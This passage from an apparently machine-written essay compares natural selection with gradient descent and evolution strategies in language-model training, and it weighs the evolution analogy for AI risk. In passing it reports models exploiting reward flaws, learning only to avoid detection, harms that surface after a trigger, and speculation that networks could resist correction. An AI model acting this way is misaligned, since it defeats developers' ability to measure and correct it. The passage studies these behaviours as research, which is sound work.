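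Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a smaller benefit and a large side effect from evolution strategies. GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same question, did better in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. They also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, while it learned the puzzles. The score stayed steady under GRPO but fell about 10 per cent below its best level under evolution strategies, and it was still falling long after the model had stopped improving at the puzzles.

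After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the model's weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Evolution strategies had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left roughly 95 per cent of them almost unchanged. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller gap, of 41 to 44 times, across four models, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

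*Hyper-ES* (2026) explains that in a space with so many dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to any useful direction. With 1.5 billion weights, the typical cosine between them is about 0.00003. Most of each change is therefore irrelevant to the task, and these irrelevant movements accumulate. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the expected squared distance of this random walk as

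α²dT/N

for d weights and T rounds. With 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant part of one step is about 7,000α long. The useful part can average at most α, because the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Useful steps add up in one direction, while random ones partly cancel, but after 500 rounds the random part is still more than 300 times as long.

This creates a kind of side effect that the breeder's equation leaves out. An old skill can deteriorate even if its gradient has no overlap with the new task's gradient, because the weights it depends on drift randomly. This need not always happen, since many of those changes may have little effect on any behaviour. Abdi and colleagues tested only one old skill in one model, and they note that a larger population would reduce the randomness.

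The experiment also doesn't predict what natural selection would do, because the score covered only the puzzles, whereas an organism's fitness depends on everything it needs to survive. Selection would tend to remove a mutation that ruined digestion, even if it also improved running.

The directed steps of gradient descent help a developer whose objective is good, because they can remove a harm while changing little else, but they can be a disadvantage when the objective is flawed, because they also move the model towards cheating if that improves its score. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the model's behaviour reasonable. They think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many models with similar weights, which is harder to exploit than the score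 of a single model.

### Harms that the optimiser does not register

Natural selection acts on a trait only through the trait's effect on reproduction, but a developer can penalize a specific harm directly, giving it a negative β of any strength. This is a large advantage if the developer can measure the harm, but if the measurement is poor, the model may learn only to avoid detection, as Ward and colleagues found.

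Harms that nobody measures resemble the late-acting harms in Williams's theory of ageing. In his formula, an effect counts in proportion to p, the share of expected reproduction it influences. In training, an effect counts roughly in proportion to the share of examples in which it appears. A harm that appears in one example in a thousand contributes a thousandth as much to the average gradient as it would if it appeared in every example. If it appears only after release, its β is zero, and it changes only through its overlap with what training rewards. With an overlap of 0.8, it would rise by 0.8 for every unit of pressure on the capability.

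Here the likeness is close, but developers have a remedy that is unavailable in natural selection. Once they discover the harm, they can add more examples of it to the training data, much as a breeder can breed only from animals that are still healthy late in life. Discovering the harm is difficult when it appears only after an unusual trigger.

### Sex, dominance and cheating genes

Sexual reproduction mixes genes from two parents, a process called recombination. This can break up a bundle that exists only because two genes are neighbours on a chromosome. If the two separate in 1 per cent of offspring, half the association disappears in about 69 generations. Recombination can't separate two effects of the same mutation, and it also breaks up useful combinations of genes.

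Gradient descent has no equivalent, since each step changes a single set of weights. Developers can sometimes achieve a similar result by cleaning the training data, if the harm came only from that data, or by using inoculation adapters, which let them store two traits in separate weights and discard one set.

Animals also carry two copies of most genes, which makes the sickle mutation a misleading comparison for models. People with one sickle copy resist malaria, but when two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and have sickle cell disease. The population therefore can't consist entirely of people with the most favourable combination. A network has one value for each weight, and a developer who finds a good combination can copy it exactly. Whether the sickle mutation or haemoglobin C spreads also depends on how common each one is, and nothing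 equivalent happens when a developer trains one model on a fixed objective.

Some genes spread without helping the organism. Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t-haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so it spreads even though it reduces male fertility. Weights don't compete to be copied into the next model, so ordinary training lacks this source of persistent harm. Some researchers speculate that parts of a network could learn to resist correction, but that would require a different mechanism.

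### Copying, restoring and starting again

Every ancestor of a living organism had to survive and reproduce, but a network can pass through a useless stage, as Lee and colleagues' noise-damaged models did before their repair. Developers can also return to a saved version, add parameters or train a new network from scratch.

These options greatly increase the number of reachable variants and make experiments easier. A researcher can test what a penalty does by training two copies of the same model that differ only in that penalty, an exact control that biologists rarely have.

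Copying also has drawbacks. A hidden harm in a popular model is present in every copy, whereas members of a natural population differ. Developers can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Evolution has often had millions of generations in which later mutations could repair the side effects of earlier ones, while a developer may have only months and a limited budget.

### What human evolution implies about AI

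The best-known evolutionary argument about AI concerns human aims rather than particular genes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet people use contraception. They infer that training an AI towards a goal may likewise produce a capable system that pursues a different one.

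If intelligence is the capability and the unintended aims are the side effect, the example shows that an optimiser can produce such a bundle. It is much weaker evidence that further training couldn't remove the side effect, because modern contraception is so recent that selection has had only a few generations to act on it. Of the four reasons a bundle may persist, the example fits the one that training has not penalised the harm.

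*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* defends the analogy by pointing to other things it predicts correctly. A species can adapt too closely to one habitat, much as a model can overfit its training data. Adaptation can also stall when no small genetic change has a consistent effect on fitness, just as training can stall when gradients are close to zero. These similarities are real, but researchers already knew about the machine-learning problems, and the similarities are too general to predict which harms will separate from which capabilities.

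Pope (2023) rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's capabilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe, as human abilities once outgrew their evolutionary origins. Pope argues that evolution slowly changed the genes that set up brains, and each brain then learned over a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genes change once.

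For most of history, nearly everything an animal had learned disappeared when it died. Culture then let people pass on some of their knowledge. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Human abilities could leap ahead because almost all of this learning had been going to waste. AI developers don't waste their computation this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

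The argument about human aims is similar. Yudkowsky and Soares's example suggests that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. In Pope's view, each person's values form during their own lifetime, so modern people result from a new training run on different data. Unlike evolution, gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour.

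Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar view of the biology in a reply to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). He holds that evolution mostly designed a learning procedure. He says another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. Part of the dispute about AI is therefore about how far genes determine what people want.

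Defenders of the analogy reply that the two levels are a side issue, because they need only one clear case from evolution in which selecting for a result failed to produce a creature that wants it. Pope's objection does rule out human history as evidence about how likely or sudden such a failure would be in AI. But it doesn't settle the question of bundled side effects, because emergent misalignment arises when gradient descent acts directly on a model's weights, with no second level involved.

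That discovery also counts against Pope's 2023 forecast that any given part of a model's training data was unlikely to catastrophically interfere with alignment methods. Two years later, a few thousand examples of bad advice were enough to cause such interference. Those examples were harmful by design, so the result doesn't show that ordinary data is equally dangerous. Pope did expect some interference, and proposed pairing each method of improving capability with each alignment method to see whether the first weakens the second. Such tests would reveal harmful side effects bundled with capabilities without relying on a comparison to evolution.

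### Selective breeding as the better analogy

Other critics of Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because breeders, like developers, choose the environment and decide which traits to reward. The critics' main example is dogs, which people bred to live with them. Most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The critics add that gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because it can adjust every weight after each batch of examples, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear.

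Selective breeding is the closer analogy for bundles, because a breeder can select against a specific harm. Its results are more mixed than the example of friendly dogs suggests. The butterfly and fly experiments were also selective breeding, and they produced one clean separation, one failure and one separation that didn't last. Breeders also created flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. The breathing trouble comes from the face shape breeders wanted, so selecting against it means accepting a longer muzzle.

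### Whether selection and gradient descent are the same process

Some writers go further and argue that selection and gradient descent are mathematically equivalent when the steps are small. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a version of this for a single network. Their procedure adds a random number with variance σ² to every weight. If the loss falls, the network keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, the network keeps the change with probability e^(−sΔL), where s is the strength of selection. For very small mutations, the average movement per step is

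−(sσ²/2)∇L

This is gradient descent with a step size of sσ²/2. The proof relies on a small mutation ε changing the loss by about ε·∇L. Half of all mutations raise the loss, and the procedure rejects these in proportion to how much they raise it, so the remaining mutations point downhill on average.

Multiplying the average movement by the slope of a harm h gives the average change in h, −(sσ²/2)∇L·∇h. This contains the same dot product as the gradient rule, so to first order, mutation and selection produce the same average side effects as gradient descent, with added noise.

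Critics object to calling this an equivalence. The noise in training comes from random batches of examples, so if two weights always rise or fall together across the examples, the noise moves them together, while random mutations move them independently. Critics also say the result is almost inevitable, because any method that compares nearby points in every direction equally will tend to follow the slope.

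The proof also leaves out much of biology. Whitelam and colleagues model one network that mutates and either keeps or discards the change, and they say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Real populations contain many competing variants, exchange genes, and live in changing environments.

The restriction to small mutations matters most for whether the harmless variant can be reached, because a large mutation can cross a ridge that gradient descent can't. At the false minimum in case D, a single mutation that increases w₂ by between 0.5 and 1 lands beyond the ridge at a lower loss. Selection would keep that mutation, and smaller changes could then lead to the harmless variant. In a network with billions of weights, however, a random change that large in every weight would almost certainly destroy the model's other abilities.
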